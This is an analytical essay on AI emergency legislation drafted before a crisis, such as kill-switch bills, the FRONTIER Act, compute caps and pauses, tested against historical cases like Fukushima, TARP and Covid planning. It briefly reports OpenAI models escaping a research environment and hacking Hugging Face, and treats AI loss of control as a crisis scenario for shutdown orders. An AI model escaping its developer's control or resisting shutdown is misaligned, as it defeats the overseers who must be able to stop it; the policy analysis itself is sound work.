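# Hidden assumptions in AI policy proposals drafted for an emergency

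## What are pre-drafted AI emergency proposals, and why write them before a crisis?

A pre-drafted AI emergency proposal is a bill, treaty text or government order written before an AI crisis so that a government can adopt it quickly during or after one. Members of the US Congress, state politicians, think tanks, campaign groups and AI companies have all produced texts that could be used this way. Some would let an official order a company to switch off a dangerous model. Others would require a company to get permission before it trains or releases a model, limit the computing power it may use, or pause development. Most concern frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. The trigger crisis, the event that would bring the text into use, might be a cyberattack by an AI system that has escaped its developer's control, an AI-assisted biological attack, or the simultaneous failure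 of AI systems that banks or power grids depend on.

The reason to draft early is mostly time. Legislators may have only days or weeks to act in a crisis, while a workable statute on a technical subject can take months to write. Haste also affects what they choose. An improvised law might ban the release of new models but not their training, which would keep the most capable systems inside the companies, where outsiders see the least of them. People who worry about AI risk disagree about whether that would be a bad law, since a ban on release would also cut the revenue that pays for training. Drafting proposals before a crisis gives them time to debate such questions.

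### Policy windows

The standard account of how such moments arise comes from the American political scientist John Kingdon. His *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) drew on interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington in the late 1970s. Kingdon described three streams that run largely independently of one another. In the problem stream, officials become convinced that something needs fixing because of a disaster, a statistic or a run of complaints. In the policy stream, congressional staff, academics and lobbyists circulate proposals. Most are dropped, and those that remain look technically workable, affordable and acceptable to politicians. The politics stream consists of elections, changes of administration and shifts in the national mood.

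A policy window is a short period in which a major policy change becomes politically possible. According to Kingdon, it opens when a pressing problem or a political change lets advocates join all three streams, and it usually closes before anyone can write a proposal from scratch. Advocates therefore often use a solution that is older than the problem, and that specialists judged workable before they knew what the problem would be.

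Milton Friedman, the free-market economist, made a blunter version of this argument in the 1982 preface to *Capitalism and Freedom*. He wrote that only a crisis, real or perceived, brings real change, and that what people then do depends on "the ideas that are lying around". He thought people with unpopular ideas had the job of keeping them available until they became politically acceptable. Kingdon's account also requires a political opening, in addition to a crisis and a ready idea. Neither account gives much reason to think that the idea people pick up will suit the crisis.

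Recent American laws fit the pattern fairly well. In *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, the blogger gabsherm traces three of them to earlier drafts. Congress passed the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), the 2008 bank rescue, within days, largely based on a short proposal the Treasury had drafted months earlier. Surveillance measures that had lacked political support formed the core of the PATRIOT Act within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, an official body on cyber defence, published more than 80 recommendations nine months before the SolarWinds hack became public in 2020, and a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents drew heavily on those recommendations.

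A draft succeeded in all of these cases, so they don't show how many drafts never had a crisis to be used in, or how many crises passed with good drafts unread. Emergency money and surveillance powers took weeks, while the reporting law took more than a year. gabsherm concedes that in all three cases the legislation came out of relationships inside government, which should worry any think tank or campaign group that has a draft but lacks those relationships.

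There was a modest opportunity to make AI policy in 2026. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates a shift in Washington to April, when the AI company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented skill at cyberattack; before then, the Trump administration had dismissed national-security worries about AI for months. In early June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. On 21 July, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, disclosed that two of its most advanced models had escaped a closed research environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) linked the hack to a new push for mandatory testing and incident reports.

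Two days after the disclosure, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the frontier-model part of their draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that seven weeks from discussion draft to bill is fast for Congress. One of the co-sponsors, Erin Houchin, cited that week's escape in a statement published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The incident gave the sponsors a problem to point to, but the substance of the bill was already in the discussion draft. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as pending in committee.

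### The Chatham House argument for off-the-shelf texts

The fullest argument for writing AI agreements in advance is *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), published in March by Chatham House, an international affairs institute in London. The paper starts from the claim that binding international limits on frontier AI are close to impossible at present, however well diplomats design the next summit. The United States has no reason to accept treaty limits on an industry it can regulate at home. China cannot accept inspections that would expose its companies' models and training methods. Smaller powers want access to the technology and fear losing investment, and international bodies have little power to enforce anything. Regulators depend on the companies for information about what the models can do.

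Wilkinson and colleagues argue that a crisis could loosen this because it changes the consequences of inaction. A sudden and highly visible disaster concentrates harm, shortens the time for decisions and weakens the people who could otherwise block them. Authority passes temporarily to a small number of officials or technical experts. The opportunity for change lasts until attention moves on, the affected interest groups regroup or another crisis takes over. The outcome depends on whether leaders present the event as a shared threat, whether anyone has recognised authority to act, whether institutions can carry out a decision, and whether the main players' incentives stay aligned long enough for the change to last.

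Wilkinson and colleagues' best evidence is the financial crisis of 2007–08. Banks failed and credit froze in all the major economies at once, officials understood how the trouble spread, and central banks, finance ministries and the G20 group of large economies were already in place. The crisis led to the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world financial system, and the Basel III rules on bank capital. WannaCry, ransomware that infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day in May 2017, led to much less. Britain centralised its response to cyber crises, but little changed internationally, which they think was because no institution had jurisdiction or a prepared mechanism.

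COVID-19 fits the argument less well. Wilkinson and colleagues class the response as improvised, but the World Health Organization had a formal procedure for declaring an international emergency and used it in January 2020. Governments then responded differently, from voluntary measures in Sweden to strict quarantine in China. A prepared procedure was evidently not enough to make states act together, even when they all faced the same virus.

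Chatham House derives three requirements from such cases for an off-the-shelf text, one that negotiators finish in advance and hold until politics allows its use. First, the text must have a fixed core, with states already agreed on the scope, main obligations, wording and means of implementation, and at least in general terms on how to deal with states that do not comply. Second, the rest of the design should be modular, so that governments can choose the sectors, actors and institutions that match the crisis, and it should include a procedure for later amendment. Third, the parties must be ready to use existing enforcement mechanisms, whether or not they also create new ones. The paper's model is the 2016 Kigali Amendment on refrigerant gases, for which a full draft was ready years before it was politically possible to adopt it.

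To make early drafting easier, Chatham House suggests leaving the hardest questions (enforcement, burden-sharing and limits on sovereignty) to a later stage of approval, so that states can support a draft without committing themselves to much. But that stage may fall in the middle of the crisis, when the paper says nobody has time to negotiate, and the most contested parts of the text would still be open. Chatham House does grant that the use of any draft depends on political will at the time, and that past crises have reliably produced governance, though not always good governance.

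### Compute, training and chips

A fixed core has to name something that a government can measure and control. In AI drafts this is often compute, the computing power used to train or run a model, counted in arithmetic operations (FLOP). A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, chips run text through the model, compare its prediction of each next token (a word or word-fragment) with the real one, and adjust the weights to reduce the error, repeating this for trillions of tokens. A common approximation for the total number of operations is 6ND, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training text. A model with one trillion weights trained on 17 trillion tokens would need about 10²⁶ operations. The FRONTIER Act would classify models above 10²⁶ operations as frontier models, according to the Office of Rep. Lori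 Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

Nvidia's H100 chip, released in 2022, can perform about 10¹⁵ such operations a second at best, and perhaps 40 per cent of that in a real training run. At that rate, 30,000 of these chips would take a little over three months to perform 10²⁶ operations. Developers then train the model further on worked examples, human ratings and tasks with checkable answers. Running the finished model takes much less computation, roughly 2N operations per token, but companies serve so many users at once that this work fills data centres too. The same chips can do both jobs. The finished weights are stored in a computer file, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model without repeating the training.

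Few companies can supply the hardware. Nvidia designs most of the chips, though Google, AMD and others design their own. TSMC makes the great majority of the advanced ones, mainly in Taiwan. It uses lithography machines to print circuit patterns onto silicon with light, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines needed for the most advanced chips. Each AI chip also needs fast memory mounted beside it, almost all of which comes from the South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung and the American company Micron. Cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google install the chips in data centres and rent out access to them. China is building its own supply chain around Huawei and the chip manufacturer SMIC, with less advanced equipment.

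### Four families of proposal

An emergency order is a government order to stop or restrict an AI model because of an immediate danger. Politico reported that the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran unveiled in July 2026, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order leading AI companies to shut down or slow a model that the government considers too dangerous.

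Licensing means that a company may not train or release a model until an authority approves. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed such a scheme in a September 2023 framework, with an independent body to oversee developers of advanced general-purpose models. The word has a different meaning in the FRONTIER Act. The government would license independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that check a developer's safety measures, and the models themselves would need no licence.

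A compute cap is a legal limit on the computing power a developer may use to train a model. In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California research group that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival, published a draft treaty with such a cap, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. In December 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and State Senator Josh Becker introduced a narrower variant, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. The bill would limit the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving laboratories may devote to recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026).

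A pause is a halt or enforced delay in developing more capable models, either for a set time or until developers meet certain conditions. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports that a California legislative package of 7 December 2026 includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. The package also provides for emergency shutdown plans, so one set of bills can include proposals from more than one of the families.

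Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by September 2026, as Bullis reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (2026). Many of them have nothing to do with emergencies. Three other texts are relevant here because they deal with the governance of the most advanced models or with AI safety more broadly. OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework on 2 June 2026, which *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines provision by provision. In November, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released a bipartisan outline for AI safety legislation (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Senator Adam Schiff had called in September for a law to put independent monitors inside AI companies (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress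 Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026). He followed on 3 December with the MONITOR Act, whose stated aim is oversight of the most advanced AI development, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service.

| Text | Author | Date | Legal status | Intended user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework for a US AI law | Blumenthal and Hawley | September 2023 | Framework, no legal force | Congress |
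| Draft international agreement on superintelligence | MIRI | November 2025 | Research draft, no legal force | National governments |
| Blueprint for a federal framework | OpenAI | 2 June 2026 | Company proposal, no legal force | Congress |
| Great American AI Act | Obernolte and Trahan | June 2026 | Discussion draft | Congress |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925, as introduced) | Obernolte, Trahan and four co-sponsors | 23 July 2026 | House bill, in committee | Department of Commerce |
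| AI Kill Switch Act (July 2026 text) | Lieu and Moran | 23 July 2026 | House bill | Secretary of Homeland Security |
| AI safety outline | Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer | 19 November 2026 | Outline for a bill | Congress |
| MONITOR Act | Schiff | 3 December 2026 | Senate bill | Federal regulators |
| Keeping Human Control of AI Act | Becker and Bonta | December 2026 | California bill | State emergency services office |
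| Package on self-improving AI | California state senators | 7 December 2026 | California bills | State authorities |

Few of the texts in this table are off-the-shelf in the Chatham House sense. MIRI's draft treaty comes closest, since no major government was anywhere near accepting its terms when it appeared, and it can't be adopted until politics changes. The Kill Switch Act is an ordinary bill designed solely for emergency action. The FRONTIER Act is mainly a law on transparency and auditing, with a section on emergency orders. The remaining texts are ordinary bills, or outlines for them, that could become law in a crisis. Any federal bill that Congress has not passed by the end of its term on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

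A crisis can both get an emergency-powers bill passed and trigger the powers it creates. If a single event has to do both, parts of the law won't be ready in time. The Kill Switch Act would require companies to build the technical means of shutting down their models, which they could hardly do in the week after an accident. The FRONTIER Act gives the government 180 days to write the rules for licensing IVOs, the bodies that are supposed to refer an imminent danger to the Secretary of Commerce.

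Even a law that passes in time can be needed for a situation its drafters did not plan for. Congress approved TARP on 3 October 2008 so that the Treasury could buy bad mortgage assets from the banks, but within two weeks the Treasury had decided to use the money to buy shares in the banks instead. The statute defined the assets loosely enough to allow the switch. With a narrower definition, Treasury officials might have had to go back to Congress while the banks were failing.

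AI drafts also depend on conditions that their writers do not always state. A compute cap needs regulators who can find the chips, a pause needs an economy that can bear the loss of investment, and a treaty needs governments that still trust one another enough to sign it. A hidden assumption is a condition that a proposal needs in order to work but neither states nor defends. It is load-bearing if its failure would defeat the proposal or force a redesign. In the most awkward cases, the event that triggers a plan also removes something the plan needs. For example, an AI-driven cyberattack could prompt a shutdown order and also knock out the networks that officials would use to send it. Because a government will use these drafts under different conditions from those in which they were written, the question for each draft is which of the conditions it needs would still hold after the crisis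 that brings it into use.

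## How can a plan's hidden assumptions be found and tested?

RAND, an American research organisation, developed a method for finding such conditions while advising the US Army on long-range planning. The Soviet Union was collapsing, and plans that extrapolated a single most likely future had lost much of their value. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) starts from an existing plan and works back to what the planners took for granted about the world.

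### Assumption-Based Planning

Dewar and colleagues define an assumption as an assertion about some characteristic of the future that underlies a plan. They left truth out of the definition because planners tend to treat their own judgements as facts. For example, planners may treat an exact count of an enemy's tanks as a fact, even though it depends on indirect measurement and could be wrong.

The first step is to list the plan's assumptions. Some are stated in the plan itself or in instructions from higher up. To find the rest, Dewar and colleagues look for statements about what the organisation will do, and ask what would have to be true for each to be the right choice. The most useful statements choose between real alternatives. An army's decision to stress attack over defence must rest on a belief about its enemy, whereas a promise to produce excellent soldiers reveals almost nothing,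 since no army would plan for bad ones. Omissions can also reveal assumptions. If a plan relies on a weapon but includes no fallback in case it fails, the planners have probably assumed that it will work.

Bills can be read the same way. A clause that lets an official order a shutdown implies that the order will reach someone able to carry it out. Readers should distinguish between what a text states, what its clauses imply, and what they only suspect.

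The next step is to sort the list. Dewar and colleagues first pick out the load-bearing assumptions, which they called "important" before Dewar's *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002) introduced the newer term. An assumption is vulnerable if a plausible event could make it fail within the period the plan covers. The assumptions to worry about are those that are both load-bearing and vulnerable.

RAND tried this on the Army's draft concept for fighting future wars. Its researchers and the concept's drafters agreed on 23 assumptions, 15 explicit and eight implicit. One was that the Army would fight alongside other nations' forces. The Army had spent a great deal preparing for this, but the assumption was not load-bearing because the Army would have operated in much the same way without them. The drafters also assumed, without saying so, that American long-range weapons would work well against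 any enemy, and the whole concept was at risk if they did not. In the sample of assumptions that Dewar and colleagues published, only the implicit ones were arguably load-bearing.

For each dangerous assumption, the planner then looks for signposts, shaping actions and hedging actions. Dewar explains them with a plan for dinner on a restaurant patio. A forecast of rain is a signpost, an observable event which shows that an assumption is failing. Phoning ahead to reserve the table is a shaping action, which makes the assumption more likely to hold. Asking in advance to borrow a neighbour's car is a hedging action, which allows the dinner to go ahead even if one's own car breaks down.

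Planners can't take every such action at once, so Dewar and colleagues offer a rule for timing. An action can wait if a signpost will give enough warning to complete it, or if it is quick enough to help even after the assumption has failed without warning. Otherwise the planner has to take it now. Few of the actions an emergency plan needs can wait, because crises tend to give little warning and most useful preparations (spare equipment, trained inspectors, agreements with other governments) take months.

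Dewar and colleagues concede that nothing done in the short term can prove that a planning method works, so they judge theirs by whether planners find it useful. They also found that it works badly on unfinished plans. When they applied it to an Army wish list of equipment, drawn up without regard to cost, they got only vague assumptions because nobody had yet made a difficult choice. The method will probably have the same problem with an outline for an AI law that leaves enforcement and funding for later. Such an outline may seem to have few hidden assumptions only because its drafters haven't yet made the decisions that would create them.

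### Testing an assumption against the crisis

RAND's test for vulnerability requires a planning horizon, which was 25 to 30 years for the Army. A pre-drafted proposal has a triggering crisis instead of a fixed horizon, so its assumptions must hold during that crisis, whether or not they hold today.

Probability notation makes the difference clear. Let A be the event that an assumption holds when officials need it, and C the event that the trigger crisis occurs. P(A) is the probability that the assumption holds, averaged over calm and crisis alike. P(A | C), read "the probability of A given C", is the probability that it holds if the crisis has occurred. The two are related as follows:

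P(A) = P(A | C) × P(C) + P(A | not C) × P(not C)

If a crisis is unlikely, P(A) depends almost entirely on how often the assumption holds without one. Suppose the chance of a crisis is 5 per cent, and the assumption holds 92 per cent of the time without a crisis but only 50 per cent of the time in one. Then P(A) is 0.874 + 0.025, or about 0.90. An official who looked at the overall record would call the assumption 90 per cent reliable, although it holds only half the time in a crisis, when the plan depends on it.

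Most plans depend on several conditions holding at once. In the example below, which uses invented numbers, a government has drafted an order to stop a dangerous AI system. The order works only if four conditions all hold.

| Condition | Ordinary times | In the crisis, given that the conditions above it hold |
|---|---|---|
| The law lets officials give the order | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Officials can tell which AI system is responsible | 0.9 | 0.5 |
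| They can reach the people who run its data centres | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Other governments stop the copies on their territory | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| All four hold | about 0.66 | about 0.08 |

The figure for ordinary times is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, which is correct if the conditions are independent, meaning that the failure of one does not change the probability of the others. They are unlikely to be independent in a crisis. The right-hand column therefore gives the probability of each condition assuming the earlier ones have held, so the product 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.3 is valid whether or not the conditions are independent. The order's chance of working falls from about two in three in ordinary times to about one in twelve in the crisis.

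The chance that all four conditions hold falls to 0.08 because the crisis makes the individual conditions less likely. Links between the conditions could not cause this drop alone. If each condition has a 0.9 chance of holding, the chance that all four hold is at least 0.6. It is exactly 0.6 if no two conditions ever fail together, because the four 10 per cent chances of failure then add up to 40 per cent. It rises to 0.9 if the conditions always fail together.

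Nobody could estimate such numbers precisely. If every figure in the crisis column were 0.1 higher, the product would be about 0.17, and if every figure were 0.1 lower, it would be about 0.03. These results differ fivefold, but both are far below 0.66. The calculation also helps a drafter decide what to work on. Even if perfect legal wording made the legal power certain, the result would rise only from 0.08 to 0.09, while doubling the chance of foreign cooperation would double the result.

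### Common causes

An event is a common cause if it both triggers a plan and disables it, as when a cyberattack prompts a shutdown order and also blocks it. Crises also use up people and money, so the specialists a plan depends on are already busy with the crisis. A confrontation that makes a treaty urgent can leave the governments concerned unwilling to talk.

A backup is a poor defence if it can fail for the same reason as the thing it backs up. If each of two communication channels has a 0.6 chance of working in a crisis, and they fail independently, there is a 0.84 chance that at least one works. If both use the same network, that chance may be only 0.6.

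A crisis can also make a condition more likely to hold. Public support for strict measures usually rises after a disaster, legislators drop their objections, and companies that resisted inspection may ask for it. Wilkinson and colleagues base their case for off-the-shelf treaties largely on this effect. For many drafts, P(A | C) will therefore be higher than P(A) for the conditions needed to adopt the measure and lower for those needed to carry it out. People who think mostly about politics may therefore overestimate a plan's chances, while engineers may underestimate them.

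RAND's method has a gap where several assumptions could fail from a common cause. A plan with M vulnerable assumptions has 2^M − 1 combinations that could fail, or 1,023 for ten assumptions. Dewar and colleagues decided that examining every combination would paralyse planners, so they should examine failures one at a time and treat a particular combination only as an exception. That is sensible for an army planning 30 years ahead. In a crisis, however, several assumptions come under threat together, and those are the combination to examine. An analyst can find it by judging whether each possible crisis would undermine each assumption. With ten assumptions and five crises, that takes 50 judgements, which is manageable.

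### Five trigger crises

The 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, as Wilkinson and colleagues summarise it, divides AI risks into malicious use, malfunction and systemic risks, which come from society's dependence on AI. These are all harms from AI, but a government might also use an AI draft because of a war or a financial panic. The five crises in the table below include some caused by AI and some with other causes. The two right-hand columns are inferences about what each crisis might do.

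| Trigger crisis | What happens | What it could weaken | What it could strengthen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | An AI system acts outside its developer's control and does, or threatens, serious harm | The developer's ability to stop the system and to describe accurately what it is doing | Support for emergency powers |
| AI-assisted attack | People use AI to carry out a major cyber or biological attack | Networks, hospitals and the time of the officials in charge | Agreement that dangerous models need controls |
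| Taiwan conflict | A war or blockade over Taiwan | The supply of new chips, and cooperation between the United States and China | Governments' readiness to direct industry |
| Investment crash | Investors suddenly stop funding AI companies and data centres | Companies' ability to pay for safety work, and politicians' tolerance of further losses | Willingness to slow a build-out that has lost its backers |
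| Rival's lead | A rival state suddenly moves well ahead in AI | Willingness to restrain developers at home | Support for government control of the leading laboratories |

The escape of OpenAI's two models in July 2026 was a small loss of control. The networks, the chip supply and the government kept working, so the escape tested very little of what a larger loss of control would.

The crises can also overlap. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that a cyberattack could cause a market panic, or that infrastructure failures could enable further attacks. A draft written for the AI-assisted attack might be used during an investment crash that the attack had caused. C must then be the combined event, and P(A | C) may be lower than for either crisis alone.

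### When the crisis damages the plan: Fukushima and the 2008 bank rescue

Japan wrote its nuclear emergency law in 1999, after an accident at a fuel plant. The law required the government to set up an off-site centre within 20 kilometres of each nuclear power station. National officials, local governments and the operator would share information and run the response from there. *Emergency Responses Required and Taken by Governments and Other Bodies*, by Japan's accident investigators, explains that the centre for Fukushima Dai-ichi was about five kilometres from the station and had dedicated lines, a videoconferencing system and a satellite connection.

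The earthquake of 11 March 2011 cut off the centre's mains electricity. The emergency power supply and communications also failed, and the staff had to move temporarily to a monitoring station next door that had a satellite phone. Four days later they left for the prefectural government's offices in Fukushima City, roughly 60 kilometres from the plant. The regulations named a substitute, a government building in Minamisoma, but it was on the same stretch of coast, about 25 kilometres north of the plant. On the day the staff left for Fukushima City, the government told everyone living between 20 and 30 kilometres from the plant to stay indoors.

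Smaller parts of the plan failed in the same way. The government's safety inspectors at the plant were reporting by satellite phone from a vehicle parked outside. Rising radiation from the accident then kept them from reaching the vehicle, and at about five in the morning on 12 March they decided to leave the site. The earthquake had also made the prefecture's headquarters unusable, and staff had to retrieve the nuclear emergency manuals from the damaged building.

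Putting the centre close to the plant made sense because its staff had to measure radiation and work with local mayors. The site would have suited an accident like the 1999 one, which involved no earthquake, tsunami or general power cut. The hidden assumption was that a nuclear accident would not coincide with another disaster.

The American bank rescue of 2008 is an example of a plan that partly failed and then recovered. Records from the officials involved explain why the Treasury switched from buying mortgage assets to buying shares in banks (see Section 1). After the investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed in March 2008, Phillip Swagel and Neel Kashkari of the Treasury wrote a memo on what to do if things got worse. In April, according to Bank Director's *Break the Glass*, they and Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson took it to Ben Bernanke, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, under the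 title "Break the Glass: Bank Recapitalization Plan". Swagel (2009) lists its four options: buy the banks' bad assets, insure them, buy stakes in the banks, or refinance risky mortgages with a government guarantee. Swagel and Kashkari had in mind a fund of $500 billion.

All four options needed approval from Congress, and there was no prospect of getting it. Swagel recalls that Paulson and Bernanke could ask for such a fund only by announcing that the financial system was on the verge of collapse, and that by then it might be too late. Only a crisis could get the plan authorized, and that crisis was also likely to make the plan harder to carry out.

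That is more or less what happened. Paulson preferred to buy the bad assets, and in September he asked Congress for $700 billion. The House rejected the bill, then passed an amended one on 3 October. The Dow Jones share index fell 18 per cent in the following week, and the Treasury no longer had time for the asset purchases. According to *Bank Capital, Phase 1* (Jester, Nason and Norton, 2018), there were more than 20,000 kinds of mortgage security to price, and even test auctions would probably have to wait until December. Swagel thought that later auctions would have handled $5 billion to $10 billion a month, so the money could have taken two years or more to spend.

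The fallback also had a hidden assumption. Treasury staff had planned to invest in banks alongside private investors, on similar terms. By early October private investors had almost disappeared, so the staff took four days to design an investment by the government alone. The heads of the nine largest American banks accepted it on 13 October. Jester and colleagues estimate that a dollar of new capital allowed a bank to lend $8 to $12, whereas a dollar spent on assets bought only a dollar's worth. Together with a federal guarantee of bank debt, the investments reduced a standard measure of stress in lending between banks from nearly 350 basis points (3.5 percentage points) to about 100, which was still twice its level before the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed.

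The loose wording that made the switch legal covered "any other financial instrument" that the Treasury judged necessary for stability, after consulting the Federal Reserve. Jester and colleagues had doubted that asset purchases would be enough, so they wanted broad authority. But by November, Swagel writes, the public had begun to turn against the programme, and officials seriously doubted that Congress would release the second half of the money. Having used the broad authority once, they felt they could not again ask for funds for one purpose and spend them on another. Swagel also believes that an open request to buy into the banks would have won no Republican votes in the House. These officials are defending their own decisions, but their accounts agree on why the original plan failed, even though the explanation doesn't flatter them.

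### When a different crisis arrives: pandemic influenza and oil

In 2020 the United Kingdom had one national strategy for a pandemic, published in 2011 after an outbreak of swine flu. It was written for influenza but was meant to be adaptable to other diseases. *Module 1* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the official Covid-19 Inquiry, shows that planners planned for half the population to have symptoms and up to 2.5 per cent of those people to die, which in a country of 67 million is as many as 837,500 deaths. The strategy's stated aim was to "cope with" 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in as little as 15 weeks.

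Hallett's first criticism is that the strategy did not adequately address how to prevent those deaths. When officials called the country well prepared, they meant that it could manage deaths on that scale. The other criticisms are that the strategy dealt with only one type of pandemic, gave too little attention to whether a response would be proportionate, and had no effective plan for the economy and society. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland could have written their own strategies, but all three adopted the same one, including its flaws.

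Responding to the coronavirus required a system to test, trace and isolate people on a large scale, which the planners had not provided. The strategy was flexible on paper, but there was no alternative ready to switch to. The Independent's *Government’s ‘fatal strategic flaws’ in Covid planning led to avoidable deaths* reported the Inquiry's finding that the country had prepared for the "wrong pandemic". Hallett added in her statement on the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Report* that the government neither applied nor adapted the strategy, and eventually abandoned it.

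Hallett traces some of this to the way officials assessed risk, which relied on single "reasonable worst-case" scenarios. She recommends assessing a range of scenarios and how different risks could combine to make an emergency worse, and she wants planners to account for the capabilities a country actually has. Her approach is close to the conditional test. An assumption might score well given an influenza pandemic but badly given a coronavirus pandemic, and a planner who uses only one version of C will miss the difference.

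The oil-sharing scheme of 1974 had the opposite problem, because the right kind of crisis came but was too small to trigger it. After the Arab oil embargo of 1973–74, a group of industrial countries founded the International Energy Agency and agreed to share oil in an emergency. The main trigger was a drop in the group's supplies of at least 7 per cent of its normal consumption. In 1979 the revolution in Iran took most of Iran's exports off the market. Other producers made up part of the loss, the net shortage stayed at about 4 or 5 per cent, and the members never activated group-wide sharing. Oil prices still more than doubled in little over a year, as companies and governments bought extra oil because they feared a worse shortage.

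The drafters had apparently assumed that the harm would be roughly proportional to the volume of oil lost, and they set the trigger accordingly. But in 1979 much of the harm came from panic buying, which a trigger based on volume could not detect. Sharing might not have helped even if the members had activated it, since moving oil between countries does not in itself stop hoarding. A lower trigger would also have risked activating a clumsy system for minor shortages. In 1984 the members agreed on a more flexible arrangement for disruptions below the threshold, with coordinated releases from stocks. They used coordinated measures in January 1991, at the start of the Gulf War.

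### Plans that worked: the Kigali Amendment and the Federal Reserve

The Kigali Amendment, which Chatham House uses as its model, limits hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), refrigerator and air-conditioner gases that contribute heavily to global warming. In 2009, Micronesia and Mauritius proposed such an amendment to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. The United States, Canada and Mexico soon proposed their own version. India, China and several Gulf states resisted for years. In 2013 the American and Chinese presidents agreed to work together on HFCs, and in October 2016 the parties to the Protocol adopted the amendment in Kigali, Rwanda.

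Most of what was needed to carry out the text was already in place. The Protocol had scientific panels, reporting rules and a fund that paid developing countries to change their equipment, and its members had used them for decades on other gases. To win over the remaining opponents, negotiators changed the draft to give developing countries later deadlines, with the latest for India, Pakistan and some Gulf states, and added an exemption for very hot climates.

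No crisis was involved, though. The opening came from diplomacy and the spread of substitute chemicals, and nothing damaged the institutions the amendment relied on. Kigali is good evidence that a text can still be adopted after seven years if an opening comes, but it doesn't show that a text would survive an emergency.

The Federal Reserve's response to the pandemic is a better test. In March 2020 investors rushed for cash, and companies struggled to borrow for even a few weeks. On 17 March the Federal Reserve revived two lending programmes from 2008, one for companies' short-term debt and one for the large dealers in government bonds. The next day it announced a programme to support money market funds, closely resembling one Swagel describes from September 2008. On 19 March it reopened arrangements to supply dollars to the same nine foreign central banks as in the earlier crisis.

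Congress had tightened the Federal Reserve's emergency powers in 2010, requiring programmes to be open to a broad class of borrowers and approved by the Treasury, but the Fed kept enough authority to act. The programmes also needed legal documents, experienced staff, banks that could act as intermediaries and a working payment system. The pandemic sent many of the people involved home, but they could work from there. P(A | C) was high because a virus does little damage to a central bank's equipment.

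The Federal Reserve also set up a new scheme for medium-sized businesses, the Main Street Lending Program. It could support up to $600 billion in loans, but it made its first ones in July and lent about $17 billion in all. Novelty was not the only reason for the low lending, since many firms disliked the terms or had other sources of money, but the old programmes were available months earlier.

### What separates the plans that worked

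Wilkinson and colleagues conclude from their own cases that governance after a crisis works best when it draws on existing institutions, expertise and monitoring. Kigali and the Federal Reserve fit that conclusion. However, an existing institution is not enough, because some of the failures had one too. Japan had an emergency centre, the United Kingdom had a health service and a pandemic strategy, and the oil-importing countries had an agency set up for the purpose.

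It seems to matter more whether the specific capacity the plan needed already existed, and whether the crisis could disable it. The Federal Reserve had its lending programmes, and the pandemic did not disrupt them. Japan had its centre, but put it where the earthquake and the radiation could both disable it. The Treasury had no way to auction 20,000 kinds of security, and the United Kingdom had no mass testing and tracing.

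Britain, Japan and the Federal Reserve each based a plan on the previous crisis. British planners wrote their strategy after swine flu, Japan wrote its law after the 1999 accident, and the Federal Reserve reused its programmes from 2008. The Federal Reserve did better because its programmes dealt with a sudden rush out of short-term lending, which a virus can cause as easily as bad mortgages can. The British and Japanese plans depended on features of the last crisis that the next one didn't share.

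Broad legal powers helped the Treasury in 2008 and the Federal Reserve in 2020, while the 7 per cent trigger left little room to respond to a smaller shortage. But broad powers help only if officials have a second plan to use them for. The Treasury had been considering investments in banks since the spring. British officials were free to adapt their strategy but did not. The same condition affects whether drafters can protect an AI proposal with signposts and hedges, because a hedge must already exist when it is needed.

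Six cases can't prove any of this. They are famous ones, picked after the results were known, and they leave out plans that worked so quietly that nobody wrote about them. The Federal Reserve can also create money and act without a vote in the legislature, which may explain its speed better than the age of its programmes does. The pattern could also be due to chance. If an analyst considers ten features of these plans, each present or absent at random, there is a better than one in four chance that at least one will perfectly separate the two successes from the four failures. The four failures are more useful individually, as proof that a particular kind of failure can happen. In each, officials had a plan ready and one of its assumptions failed.

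## What do emergency shutdown orders assume?

Under the main American drafts, a shutdown order is only as effective as the developer's control over the model. An official who decides that a model is dangerous tells its developer to turn it off, and the government does not turn it off itself. This looks like the simplest kind of emergency measure because nobody has to count the world's chips or negotiate a treaty first.

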